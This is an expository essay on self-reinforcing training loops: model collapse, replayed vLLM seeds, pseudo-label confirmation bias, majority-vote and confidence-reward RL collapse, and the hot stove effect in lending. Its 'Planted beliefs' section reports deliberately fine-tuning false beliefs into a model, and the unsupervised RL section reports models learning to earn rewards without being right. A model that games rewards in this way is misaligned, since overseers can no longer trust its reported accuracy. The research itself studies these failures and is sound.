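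p(1 − p)/n × 1/(k + 1)².

The series 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … adds up to about 0.64, so the total variance never exceeds 0.64 × 0.21/n. With 1,000 tosses per batch, the standard deviation is therefore at most about 0.012. The belief settles close to 0.7 and never reaches 0 or 1.

Accumulating data therefore limits drift, but it doesn't correct an error in the original data. The average belief is still 0.7, and almost every run now ends near that value. This is useful if the original data were right, but otherwise it makes their error more likely to persist.

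Correction requires real tosses. Write α for the real share of each round's data, which is 1 − λ in the notation used earlier. If each round's data replace the last and the number of tosses is large,

next belief = (1 − α) × current belief + α × 0.5.

Subtracting 0.5 from both sides gives

next error = (1 − α) × current error.

With α = 0.1, the error falls from 0.20 to 0.070 in ten rounds. With α = 0.01, it takes 69 rounds to halve, but it still tends to zero. So the size of the real share determines how fast the belief moves, while having any real share at all changes where it ends up. (With a limited number of tosses, the belief keeps fluctuating around 0.5. At 1,000 tosses a round and α = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 0.036.)

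Keeping all the old data protects against the loss of variety, but it means that adding real tosses corrects the error much more slowly. The original batch stays in the record, along with all the simulated tosses that reflect its error. If the record holds k batches, the next one multiplies the error by 1 − α/(k + 1). With α = 0.1, the error is still 0.16 after ten rounds, and it takes about 1,500 rounds to fall to 0.10, compared with seven if the forecaster discards old data.

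Briesch and colleagues compared several of these regimes over 50 generations. They measured diversity as the average number of edits needed to turn one expression into another, adjusted for length. When new output replaced all the old data, the model was producing only one expression by generation 39. When new output replaced a tenth of the data each round, diversity fell by 68 percent. When the data accumulated, diversity fell by about 36 percent with no fresh real data, 22 percent if a tenth of each addition was real, and 11 percent if a quarter was.

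They conclude that fresh data can slow the decline in diversity but not stop it, and they expect diversity to reach zero eventually in every regime. The experiment doesn't establish this, because each result comes from one run and 50 generations may be too few to tell a decline to zero from one that levels off above it. Their temperature setting may also matter if it makes the sampler favour common outputs every round. In an accumulating record, random errors have a limited total effect, but repeated pushes in the same direction do not. Those pushes shrink like 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which add up without limit. With no real data coming in, such a sampler could therefore wear away variety even if nobody deletes anything. Fresh real data push the other way, so they could halt the decline before diversity reaches zero.

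Wang and colleagues prove that a model can recover the truth if fresh real data keep arriving. In their setting, each round adds real and synthetic samples to everything collected so far, and a learner fits the whole collection. They assume that this learner, given n clean samples, would have an error of at most a constant times n^(−r), and that the measure of error satisfies a mild condition called convexity. The error after t rounds is then at most a constant times

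t^(−min(r, α)),

with an extra logarithmic factor if r and α are equal. The coin shows where α comes from: multiplying together the factors 1 − α/(k + 1) gives a number that shrinks like t^(−α). This can be extremely slow. With α = 0.1, halving the error takes about 2¹⁰, or roughly 1,000, times as many rounds as have already passed.

In one experiment, a language model with about 125 million parameters was fine-tuned for 50 rounds on Wikipedia text, its own output or a mixture of the two. When it trained only on its own output, the variety of its text collapsed. When one-tenth of the training text came from Wikipedia, its output stayed varied, and it kept getting better at predicting Wikipedia text it hadn't trained on.

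### When the real data are wrong too

Suppose whoever records the real tosses misses some of the tails, so that 60 percent of the recorded tosses are heads. The forecaster's belief then moves from 0.7 to 0.6 and stays there. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that if the real samples always come from the same biased distribution, the loop converges to that distribution as fast as it would have converged to the truth with unbiased samples. Their Wikipedia experiment couldn't have revealed such a bias, because the test text came from the same source as the training text and would share its gaps.

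Recovery is possible if the bias in new real data fades. If it shrinks at least as fast as t^(−q), the error after t rounds is at most a constant times t^(−min(r, q, α)), again apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The slowest of the three processes limits the speed of recovery, but the early bias causes no permanent error, even though the biased samples and all the output based on them stay in the collection. In simulations where Wang and colleagues controlled how fast the bias faded, the error shrank at roughly the rate this formula gives. The proof doesn't directly cover cross-entropy, the error measure normally used to train language models. It also assumes that every text is either real or synthetic, whereas people often edit what a model wrote.

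Models that train on each other's output may settle on wrong estimates even if each also receives accurate real data. For example, two forecasters each estimate the probability that their own coin lands heads, which is 0.5 for one coin and 0.7 for the other. In every round, each trains on one-tenth real tosses of its own coin and nine-tenths simulated tosses from the other forecaster. Their estimates settle at about 0.595 and 0.605.

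Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, analyse in general networks of models that train on each other's output. For a single model that mixes its own output with real data, the best fit to the real data is a fixed point. In a network it usually isn't, unless all the models have the same real data and fit them in the same way. Training on each other's output also makes the models more alike. Wei and colleagues find that a fixed point is stable if the weight on synthetic data is small enough, and that the threshold depends on which models train on which others' output.

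### Replayed random numbers

The coin results assume fresh random numbers in every round. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) shows that language models can lose variety much faster when the random numbers are reused. The paper studies vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. To choose each token (a word or part of a word), vLLM draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number. A user can fix these draws by setting a seed, the value from which the program generates its random numbers.

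If a whole batch of prompts shares one seed, every text gets the same random draws at the same step, so a token with a favourable draw appears in many unrelated texts. Training on those texts makes the token more probable. If the next generation uses the same seed, the token gets the same favourable draw and appears even more often. With a new seed each generation, the draws would favour different tokens and their effects would tend to cancel out.

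In each generation, Liu and Han had a model continue 4,200 passages from Wikipedia, kept 2,100 of the results after a quality filter, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. They measured variety as the fraction of four-word sequences that were unique. Four ways of setting the seed gave these results between the starting model's output and generation 3:

| Seed | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
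|---|---|---|
| One seed for all prompts, same every generation | 0.981 → 0.152 | 0.983 → 0.051 |
| One seed for all prompts, new every generation | 0.981 → 0.955 | 0.983 → 0.981 |
| A seed for each prompt, same every generation | 0.999 → 0.998 | 0.999 → 0.999 |
| A seed for each prompt, new every generation | 0.999 → 0.999 | 0.999 → 1.000 |

The rapid loss occurred only when the prompts shared a seed and the next generation reused it. Across seven models, the score fell to between 0.045 and 0.38 under this combination but stayed at 0.98 or higher with independent seeds. Liu and Han ran most settings only once, but a second seed gave the same contrast in the three models where they tried it. They also tested the two StableLM models at a temperature of 0.7 and found no rapid loss.

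In the smaller StableLM model, the phrase that spread was a string of capitalised words found in none of the prompts. It appeared in two of the starting model's texts and, three generations later, in every text that Liu and Han measured. When they then gave each prompt its own seed, the phrase still appeared in 46 percent of the texts, so the model had learned a phrase that first arose by chance from the random numbers.

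A new shared seed in each generation slows this process but doesn't prevent it. By generation 8, a single phrase had spread to 15 percent of the texts from one model and 30 percent from another. Liu and Han therefore recommend a separate seed for every prompt. Even with separate seeds, five of their eight models drifted slowly and the other three became incoherent. The incoherence didn't show up in the count of unique sequences because the nonsense was varied.

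Some published results on model collapse may therefore partly reflect how the researchers set their seeds. Liu and Han found signs of a shared seed in the released data of one peer-reviewed experiment with the model Gemma-2-27B. In one iteration, three-quarters of the rows were texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times, close to the 64 copies the experiment's sampling script would produce. Liu and Han don't claim to know how much this affected the experiment's conclusions, and they didn't check which other reports of rapid collapse used a replayed seed.

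## What happens when a model labels its own training data?

Refitting the coin forecaster on its own outputs changes its forecast only by chance. But a model that labels data usually gives each example only the most likely label, so the labels don't record how uncertain the model was. Training on those labels can turn a slight preference for a wrong answer into near certainty.

Researchers in image recognition know the problem from pseudo-labelling, a way to train with few hand-made labels. A developer trains a network on images that people have labelled, then uses it to label a much larger set of unlabelled images. The developer trains the network further on these new labels, has it relabel the images, and repeats the cycle.

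Suppose the network gives a picture of a deer a 60 percent chance of showing a dog. Rounding this prediction gives the label "dog". Cross-entropy, the usual measure of misfit, is then −log p, where p is the network's probability for "dog". This is 0.51 at p = 0.6 and reaches zero only at p = 1, so training keeps raising p. Networks also tend to treat similar images alike, so the probability of "dog" tends to rise for other deer in the same pose.

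Without rounding, the picture would keep a label of 60 percent dog and 40 percent deer. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network reproduces those figures, so 60 percent would be a fixed point, just as 0.7 was for the coin. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, used unrounded labels but added a penalty for uncertain predictions, to push the network towards a single class. This penalty has much the same effect as rounding, but acts more slowly. In a two-class version with their penalty weight of 0.4, a network able to fit every label perfectly would raise the probability of dog from 0.60 to 0.66, 0.74 and 0.83 in three rounds.

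Arazo and colleagues call this fitting of a network's own wrong labels "confirmation bias". They found that the network's certainty about its wrong predictions rose sharply during training. Their main test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with true labels for only 500 images. The network trained on batches of 100 images, which contained about one truly labelled image each. It misclassified 52 percent of the validation images. When every batch included at least 16 truly labelled images, the error fell to 35 percent.

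Mixup reduced the error further. It blends pairs of images and their labels in the same proportion, which discourages extreme confidence. Mixup alone brought the error down to 32 percent, and mixup with 16 true labels per batch brought it down to 14 percent. With 4,000 labelled images, the minimum number of true labels per batch made little difference (7.2 percent error without it and 6.9 percent with it), presumably because ordinary batches already had enough. Repeating the labelled images more often did not always help either. With 500 labelled images and 64 of them in every batch, the error rose again to 19 percent.

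These true labels are outside data, but they correct the network less directly than real tosses correct the coin forecaster. No person has labelled the picture of the deer, so the correction to its wrong label has to come from other images that the network treats as similar. This largely failed in one of the architectures that Arazo and colleagues tried. The network fitted its wrong labels without properly learning the 500 true ones, and its error stayed near 30 percent until the researchers added more varied training images and other safeguards.

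Pham, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Meta Pseudo Labels*, used the true labels to correct the labelling network, whereas other researchers averaged that network over time or used only its more confident labels. One network labels images to train a second, and the first is rewarded according to how well the second then does on images with true labels. In a toy problem, 2,000 points formed two interlocking crescents, and only six points were labelled. Ordinary pseudo-labelling typically misclassified half the points, including some of the six. With the feedback, the networks usually separated the crescents correctly.

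### The majority-vote loop

Language models often label their own data by majority vote. The model answers a question several times, and the most common answer becomes the label. Suppose there are two possible answers, the model gives the wrong one with probability p, and each label comes from three independent samples. The label is wrong if all three samples are wrong or exactly two are, which has probability

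p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³.

If the developer refits the model until it gives each answer as often as the labels do, the share of correct labels becomes the next value of p. Starting from 0.60, p rises to 0.648, 0.716 and 0.803, and reaches 0.998 after six rounds. Starting from 0.40, it falls to 0.352, 0.284 and 0.197 and continues towards zero, so the model becomes almost always wrong.

The fixed points satisfy 3p² − 2p³ = p, or p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0, so they are 0, ½ and 1. The fixed point at ½ is unstable, because a small deviation from it grows by half each round. The other two are stable, and a deviation of 1 percent from either shrinks to about 0.03 percent in one round. A model that is always wrong (p = 1) is therefore in a stable self-confirming error. Nothing held the coin forecaster's wrong belief in place, but this model returns to its error after any disturbance that leaves p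 above one half.

Using more samples per vote speeds this up without moving the fixed points. With 15 samples, a model that is wrong 60 percent of the time gets a wrong label 79 percent of the time instead of 65 percent, and one that is wrong 40 percent of the time gets a wrong label 21 percent of the time instead of 35 percent. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two kinds of error. A small vote can miss the model's most common answer by chance, and a larger vote makes this less likely. But if the most common answer is itself wrong, the label error may not shrink, no matter how much data the model trains on.

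When there are more than two possible answers, a wrong answer can win with less than half the votes. If 30 percent of a model's samples give the right answer, 40 percent give the same wrong answer and the rest are scattered among other answers, a vote over many samples will choose the wrong one.

Developers usually combine voting with reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a score, called a reward, for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat attempts that scored well. In test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, every answer that matches the majority receives a reward of 1 and every other answer receives 0. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when the majority is wrong, correct answers receive no reward and the wrong answer becomes more frequent, which increases its share of the next vote. The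 paper also reports that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder, so the method is least reliable on the questions where a model has the most to learn.

A right answer can also become so rare that majority voting is very unlikely to recover it. In the example with three samples, once p reaches 0.998, the right answer wins fewer than one vote in 50,000. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window*, study this process and criticise earlier work for treating bad labels as a fixed flaw instead of one that worsens during training. Weak majorities are especially suspect, and *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding an answer only when the votes are sharply concentrated on it.

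### Error avalanching

A model that labels its own data can still improve if it produces the labels with a better method than the one it is learning. Zhang and Parkes (2023) showed this with addition in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Is a Policy Improvement Operator*. Their 582-million-parameter model could add numbers directly or digit by digit. Working digit by digit, it could add longer numbers than it had trained on, so those answers could serve as labels for teaching it to add directly. Once it had learned to add those numbers directly, it could add even longer ones.

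In such a sequence, each version trains on the mistakes of the one before, so small errors can compound until training breaks down, often within a few rounds. Zhang and Parkes call this error avalanching and used two checks to limit it. The model guessed each sum five times, each time after a different number of digit-by-digit steps, and the majority became its answer. It also solved every problem in both orders, such as 141 + 123 and 123 + 141, and the program discarded the problem if the answers differed.

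After training on correct examples with up to six digits, the model taught itself in 22 steps to add numbers of up to 28 digits. It failed at the next step because too many errors had built up. The final version was right at least 98 percent of the time on sums of up to 29 digits, 88 percent at 30 digits and 2 percent at 34.

The checks slowed the avalanche by removing mistakes that varied between attempts, but they would not remove a consistent mistake. For example, if the model always dropped a carry in the twelfth column, both orders would give the same wrong sum, and that sum would become a training label.

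### Reinforcement learning on a model's own confidence

Training can reward a model for confidence alone, without any vote. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded low entropy, meaning that the model puts most of its probability on a few possible next tokens. The average score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five benchmarks rose from 50 to 58 percent, and its score on AIME, a set of 30 hard competition problems, rose from 11 to 27 percent. In the runs where they tracked both, accuracy and confidence rose together.

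Some of this gain came from learning to present answers properly. When Prabhudesai and colleagues rewarded only the correct format, the average score rose to 53 percent, a gain about a third as large as the full improvement. They also tested the models on the training questions for all but one benchmark, though training never used the correct answers.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, ran this kind of training for longer and found that the gains did not last. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check an answer against the correct one. The unsupervised version has no correct answers to check against.) They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, majority-vote rewards worked as well as rewards based on the true answers,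 or better. Later, the model's answers to the same problem agreed with each other more and more while its accuracy fell.

He and colleagues compared five rewards, tuning the settings for each:

| Reward | What earns a high reward | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Matching the most common answer | Accuracy declined slowly |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Accuracy declined slowly |
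| Probability | A high probability for the whole response | Responses became too short |
| Token-level entropy | Little uncertainty per token, on average | Text became repetitive |
| Trajectory-level entropy | High average log-probability of the chosen tokens | Text became repetitive |

Rewarding a response's total probability favors short responses because each added token usually lowers that probability. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.35, while one of 100 tokens has a probability of about 0.00003. Rewarding the average over tokens removes this advantage, but a model can raise the average by padding its answer with predictable repetitions. Nearly all the settings that He and colleagues tried eventually led to a decline. When they combined the most stable ones, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 training steps.

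They also analyse why confidence grows. Let p be the probability of the majority answer. If each round of training runs to completion, the next value is

p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the latest model. In other words, the odds of the majority answer are multiplied by e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer at 0.60 moves to 0.80 and then to 0.92. A larger β slows this down but doesn't change the destination. He and colleagues prove that the model ends up giving only its initial majority answer, on the assumptions that the majority never changes and that every update makes it more probable.

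This theorem can explain the rise in accuracy but not the later fall. Suppose the majority answer is right on six problems out of ten, and the model gets those six right 70 percent of the time and the other four right 20 percent of the time. Its accuracy is 50 percent. If it came to give the majority answer every time, its accuracy would rise to 60 percent and stay there. But in several of the runs that collapsed, the rewards eventually almost never matched the true ones, so some majority answers must have changed from right to wrong, which violates the theorem's first assumption.

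A more likely cause of the fall is that all the problems share one set of weights, so training on some answers changes others. A model that gave the same answer to every question would win every vote. Results from He and colleagues fit this explanation. When they trained for 600 steps on 32 or 128 problems, the model stayed stable, but with 512 or more it learned to earn rewards without being right. They suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems with small, local changes, whereas a large set forces changes that affect its behaviour everywhere.

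To see whether training corrected mistakes or only reinforced existing preferences, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding confidence, measured as low trajectory-level entropy. They then checked its greedy answer, the one it gives when it always chooses the most likely next token. Only three of the 25 answers changed in correctness, two from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. In the two that improved, the response with the highest reward was usually right even while the greedy answer was wrong, so rewarding confidence happened to favour the correct solution.

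Training on other problems could also correct the model's answers to those two. He and colleagues trained the model on six different problems, one at a time, whose highest-reward response was mostly wrong. Training made the model more confident in those wrong answers, yet its greedy answers to the two test problems changed from wrong to right. Both test problems were already known to improve when the model trained on them directly, so the experiment doesn't show how often training on one problem would correct an arbitrary mistake on another.

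A larger test gave similarly mixed results. He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong and trained the model on its own votes. After 100 steps, none of its majority answers on those problems were right, but its scores on two other sets of problems had improved. A model's test scores can therefore improve even when training on its own answers makes some of its errors more certain.

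He and colleagues suggest using the collapse as a low-compute test of which models will benefit from ordinary reinforcement learning. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse gained more from training with true answers. They say the test needs no true answers, but they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1 percent of the rewards match the true rewards, so finding that point requires the true answers.

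### Planted beliefs and the answer key

He et al. expect more from rewards that don't depend on the model's confidence, such as the result of running a program. Running a program reliably shows what it does, but not whether it does what somebody asked for. If a model misunderstands the request and writes its program accordingly, the program's output will reflect the same misunderstanding.

Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) tested this in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* by planting two misreadings in Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model. They fine-tuned it to read "at most n" as "less than n", and to count from zero when asked for the k-th smallest number, so that it gave the second smallest when asked for the first. The model misread "at most n" in 92 percent of test answers after strong planting and 75 percent after weaker planting. It misread "k-th smallest" at least 99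 percent of the time in both cases.

Chauhan and colleagues then had the model write its own exercises in a loop, asking for 3,000 tasks each round. A typical task had a one-sentence specification, such as "count the prices that are at most the limit", along with a program for it and an example input. Running the program on the input gave the answer key, meaning the answers that count as correct during training. The same model attempted each task eight times, seeing the specification and the input but not the program. Chauhan and colleagues kept only tasks where between one and seven attempts matched the key, and trained the model on up to two matching solutions for each.

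They varied the source of the key. In some runs it came from the planted model's own program, and in others from a program that the model as it was before planting wrote for the same specification. A control group of runs left out tasks about the planted misreadings. After three rounds, the shares of correct answers on "at most n" questions were:

| Run | After planting | Own program as key | Control | Unplanted model's program as key |
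|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong planting, seed 0 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Strong planting, seed 1 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Weak planting, seed 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Weak planting, seed 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

The misreading was in the planted model's own key, so that key couldn't correct it. In the first round with strong planting, the researchers could check 431 "at most" tasks, and in all of them the program counted only the numbers below the limit. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that this was nearly guaranteed, since they had also trained the model to write such programs. The result for the other key is more informative because it shows that the loop could move the model towards the truth when the answers came from a source without the error. One of these runs continued for six rounds, and its share of correct answers reached 0.88.

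In the weakly planted control runs, the share of planted answers fell from 0.75 to 0.61 and 0.71, but the model had mostly switched to other wrong answers. Measuring only that share would have made the error look partly corrected.

Running the model's own programs did correct mistakes about the programming language. Python rounds ties to the nearest even number, so 54.5 becomes 54, but the original model predicted results such as 55 in 61 percent of its answers. After three rounds of refitting on answer keys produced by running the programs, that share fell to 4 percent in both seeds. Python determines the rounded result, so the model could write the program without supplying the answer. When the key was the model's own prediction of the output, the share was 67 percent in one seed and 42 percent in the other.

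The experiment, reported in a preprint, used one small model and two random seeds for each planting strength, and results differed widely even between runs with the same planting. All four runs favoured the unplanted model's key, but this would happen by chance one time in 16. The main limitation is that Chauhan and colleagues knew which model could write a good key, because they had planted the error themselves and still had the model from before. A developer facing an unknown error has no such reference, and another model may share the mistake. Chauhan and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper limit on what a different key writer can achieve.

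### Why a correct key was not enough

The unplanted model's answer key hardly changed the other misreading, counting from zero. After six rounds in the strongly planted run, the model still counted from zero in 96 percent of its answers, even though the key was right on most of these tasks. The obstacle was the filter, which kept only tasks solved between one and seven times out of eight.

If each attempt matches the key with probability q, independently of the others, a task passes the filter with probability

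1 − (1 − q)⁸ − q⁸.

This is 0.99 at q = 0.5, but 0.08 at q = 0.01 and 0.008 at q = 0.001. A model that almost always follows a false belief almost never produces the correct answer, so it fails all eight attempts at nearly every task that could correct it, and the filter discards those tasks. In the first round of the strongly planted run, the model wrote more than 400 tasks about the k-th smallest number, and one passed.

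The filter removes tasks that are of little use for training. The method trains on the model's own correct solutions, so it has nothing to copy when the model never solves a task and little to gain when the model always does. Common forms of reinforcement learning have the same weakness, because they compare the rewards of several attempts and learn nothing when all the rewards are equal. The filter also limits the strengthening of false beliefs, because when the key agrees with a firmly held false belief, most attempts match the key and the model gets few chances to strengthen that belief.

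With "at most n", a few correct answers passed the filter, which made later correct answers more likely. In the fastest run, the filter admitted 9, 38 and 76 of these tasks in the first three rounds, while the share of correct answers rose from 0.03 to 0.58, with most of the increase in the last step. But admitting more tasks at the start didn't guarantee a fast correction. The runs that began with 17 to 31 admitted tasks had reached only 0.23 to 0.29 by the same point.

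The misreading of "k-th smallest" eventually weakened in one run. Its share fell from 0.98 or more to 0.90 after the model trained on only eight such tasks, two of which had the wrong key. The filter then began to admit many more, and the share fell to 0.61. Chauhan and colleagues don't know why this happened in that run and not in another with the same starting point. They suggest that more attempts, hints or a worked example might start a correction, but didn't test these.

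### Why the corrected model failed on nearby cases

Chauhan and colleagues also tested the model on neighbours, which are questions close to a false belief where the belief gives the right answer. For "at most n", a neighbour is a list that doesn't contain n. In the list 3, 5, 8, 8, 12, two numbers are at most 7 and two are less than 7, so the misreading gives the right count.

As the model learned to include numbers equal to the limit, it began to get these questions wrong. In the fastest run, the share of answers that were too high rose from 0.07 to 0.38 after three rounds and 0.46 after six. In the other runs with the same kind of key, it reached 0.18 to 0.24. The model often included the next number above the limit, as in one answer that listed 17 among the prices that were at most 16. This happened most when the next number was only one above the limit, and never when the list contained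 no larger number.

The training data could hardly have ruled out this mistake. Suppose the limit for the list above is 8. The correct answer is four, and the faulty rule "count up to the nearest number at or above the limit" also gives four, while the old misreading gives two. The faulty rule differs from the correct one only when the limit is missing from the list. With a limit of 7, the correct answer is two, but the faulty rule still gives four. Of the 10,924 "at most" tasks the model wrote in these runs, only four had a list without the limit. As with the seller's belief about price B, the loop produced almost no data that could expose the error.

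The model may also have learned the faulty rule directly from the filtered solutions, because the filter checked only their final answers. Chauhan and colleagues could read the listed numbers in 840 of the training solutions, and 95 of these included a number above the limit but still gave the correct total. The rule may also have come from the planting itself, since all its examples had the limit in the list. The experiment can't distinguish between these causes.

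A similar shift appeared after the model learned how Python computes remainders when one number is negative. It then answered −90 % 9 with 9 instead of 0 much more often. But one control run, which never trained on such cases, also picked up some of this error, so the correction wasn't the only cause.

The obvious remedy is to train on neighbours too, so Chauhan and colleagues asked the planted model to write tasks in which the limit was missing from the list. It wrote none in 2,061 checkable attempts. The original model succeeded in 27 percent of its checkable attempts, so the planting caused the failure. Instead of changing the list, the planted model often changed the specification, adding a clause such as "the cap itself does not count".

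Such a clause makes the old misreading correct. The unplanted model's program followed the specification as written and counted only numbers below the limit, so its key agreed with the planted belief. Chauhan and colleagues had taken agreement between the two programs as a sign that the limit was missing, and discovered the mistake only when they inspected the lists afterwards. Both runs with these tasks corrected the misreading more slowly than the earlier runs, with 0.14 and 0.10 correct after three rounds. Neither run included any real neighbours in its training data, so we still don't know whether neighbours would prevent the faulty rule.

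## What happens when a model's decisions choose which outcomes it sees?

A lender finds out whether somebody would repay a loan only by making the loan. *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) studies a simple version of this problem. Each repaid loan earns the lender 1, each default costs it 1, and a refusal earns nothing, so the lender should lend to anyone who is more likely than not to repay.

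Suppose the lender keeps lending to a group of applicants until the group's defaults outnumber its repayments. If 70 percent of borrowers in a group would repay, a loan earns 0.4 on average, but there is still a 43 percent chance (0.3/0.7) that defaults will outnumber repayments at some point, usually within the first few loans. The lender then refuses everyone in the group. The record can't improve without new loans, so the lender forgoes an average of 0.4 per applicant indefinitely. Its belief is a decoy, like the seller's belief about price B, because refusing the group earns zero, as the lender expects.

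In a bad group, only 30 percent of borrowers would repay. Even if the first few do, defaults are certain to outnumber repayments eventually, and the lender then stops lending. This takes 2.5 loans on average and costs the lender 1 in total. The lender therefore always identifies a bad group, but has a 43 percent chance of never finding out that a group is good.

### The hot stove effect

In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) call this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove won't sit on a cold one either. People and organisations tend to repeat what has worked, so they drop options that at first look worse than they are. Denrell and March show that this creates a bias against risky and unfamiliar options, even in people who don't mind risk or change.

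Slower learning reduces the bias but also means staying longer with options that really are bad. For example, if the lender stopped only when defaults exceeded repayments by three, its chance of giving up on a good group would fall from 43 to 8 percent, but a bad group would cost it 3 instead of 1.

A milder form of the bias appears when a bad impression reduces further trials without ending them. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which an option's payoffs are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner samples the option twice, then samples it ten more times if the first two payoffs average above 0 and only once more otherwise. The average of all the sampled payoffs has an expected value of −0.14 and is negative 59 percent of the time.

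To see why, suppose the first two payoffs average 1. The ten new payoffs have an expected average of 0, so the expected overall average falls to 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, the single new payoff brings the expected overall average only to −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but a bad start is diluted less, which biases the overall average downward.

This bias disappears as samples accumulate, because the learner never stops sampling. Sampling less slows the correction of an underestimate, but the learner would have to stop sampling to prevent it. Denrell shows that selective sampling affects Bayesian learners too. If their payoffs and prior beliefs follow bell curves and a better impression leads to a larger sample, their beliefs are right on average, but most of them end up below that average.

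Similar traps arise when people choose which information to attend to. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* describes an experiment in which people's choices became biased because they attended to only some features of the options.

### Why even the best plan can stop too early

The lender in the first example considers only the next loan. A lender who planned ahead would accept more losses, but could still give up on a good group, just as the patient seller could give up on price B. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied this problem for a seller choosing among a fixed set of prices. According to Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, he showed that when future profits count for less than present ones, even a seller who follows the best possible plan may never learn the true demand.

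For example, suppose the lender thinks a group is equally likely to be good or bad, and values the income from each applicant 5 percent less than that from the one before. Its best plan is to stop lending to the group once defaults exceed repayments by three. By then it gives the group only a 7 percent chance of being good, and the possible future profit doesn't justify another loan. With a discount of 1 percent, the best plan is to stop at a difference of four, which reduces the chance of giving up on a good group from 8 to 3 percent. That chance stays above zero for any discount, however small.

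Harrison and colleagues show that learning can also stop while the seller is still uncertain. In one of their examples, a customer accepts price p with probability 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p, and the seller doesn't know which formula is right. At a price of 1, both give a probability of 0.5, so a sale or a refusal gives no evidence about which is right. A seller who gives the second formula a probability of two-thirds, and wants only to maximise expected revenue from the next customer, charges exactly 1, so the belief stays at two-thirds. The best price is about 0.78 if the first formula is right and 1.33 if the second is, so the seller loses 8 or 6 percent of the possible revenue.

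The remedy is to avoid prices at which the two formulas give the same prediction. Harrison and colleagues prove that if a seller always chooses prices at which the predictions differ by at least a fixed amount, the seller's belief approaches the truth exponentially fast. They also give two modified versions of the short-sighted policy that keep the total expected loss below a constant, however many customers arrive.

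### Optimistic labels

A lender could also lend to a random 1 percent of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. Suppose a good group has one more default than repayments. It would take an average of 2.5 loans, and so about 250 applicants, for repayments to equal defaults. A larger random share would shorten the wait. Any fixed share would eventually correct the error, but the lender would also keep lending to groups that it rightly considers bad.

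Pacchiano and colleagues instead focus the experiments on applicants about whom the lender has little evidence. Their method, called PLOT, first trains a model on the loans made so far. When new applicants arrive, it adds some of those the model would reject to the data, labeled as if they had repaid. It then trains a copy of the model on the enlarged data, and the lender makes a loan if the copy predicts repayment. Afterwards, the lender discards the invented labels and keeps the real outcomes of the loans it made.

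One invented repayment can change the prediction enough for the applicant to get a loan when the data contain few similar borrowers, but it makes little difference once many similar borrowers have defaulted. If the model is too optimistic, it therefore approves loans that default, and those defaults make its later predictions less optimistic.

In the example with groups, if the invented label has the weight of ten repayments, the lender keeps lending to a group until defaults exceed repayments by eleven. Its chance of giving up on a good group is then less than one in 10,000, and it loses an average of 11 on a bad group. As the weight increases, the chance of getting trapped falls exponentially, while the average loss on a bad group rises only linearly. But a fixed weight never removes the trap completely. In Pacchiano and colleagues' proof, the weight grows over time, so the lender eventually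 lends again to a group with only a few defaults.

They prove that, with high probability, the total loss from wrong decisions grows at most logarithmically with the number of applicants. They assume that the model can represent the true repayment probabilities, that these probabilities change smoothly from one kind of applicant to another, and that none is too close to one-half. They also assume that applicants arrive independently from an unchanging population and that the lender learns each outcome immediately, whereas real borrowers may take years to repay or default.

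Pacchiano and colleagues tested PLOT with a small neural network on three data sets, none of which contained loan repayments. The tasks were to accept people with incomes above $50,000, bank customers who responded to marketing, and images of the digit 5. PLOT matched or beat the other methods, including a greedy one and one that accepted some cases at random. When the basic model rejected a case, PLOT was three to five times as likely to reverse the decision for a good case as for a bad one. These experiments support the method but don't test the guarantee, because they gave the invented labels a fixed weight of 1 and didn't use the settings required by the proof.

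### Pessimism and the subprime trap

An optimistic lender acts on the highest repayment rate it considers plausible, and a pessimistic lender acts on the lowest. Suppose each needs a rate of at least 50 percent and has a margin of error of 20 points. If the optimist estimates 40 percent, it treats the rate as 60 and lends, and the outcomes reduce its margin of error. If the pessimist estimates 60 percent, it treats the rate as 40 and refuses, so it sees no outcomes and its margin of error never shrinks. Pessimism makes sense when a single mistake could ruin the lender, but it prevents the lender from learning that a risk was acceptable.

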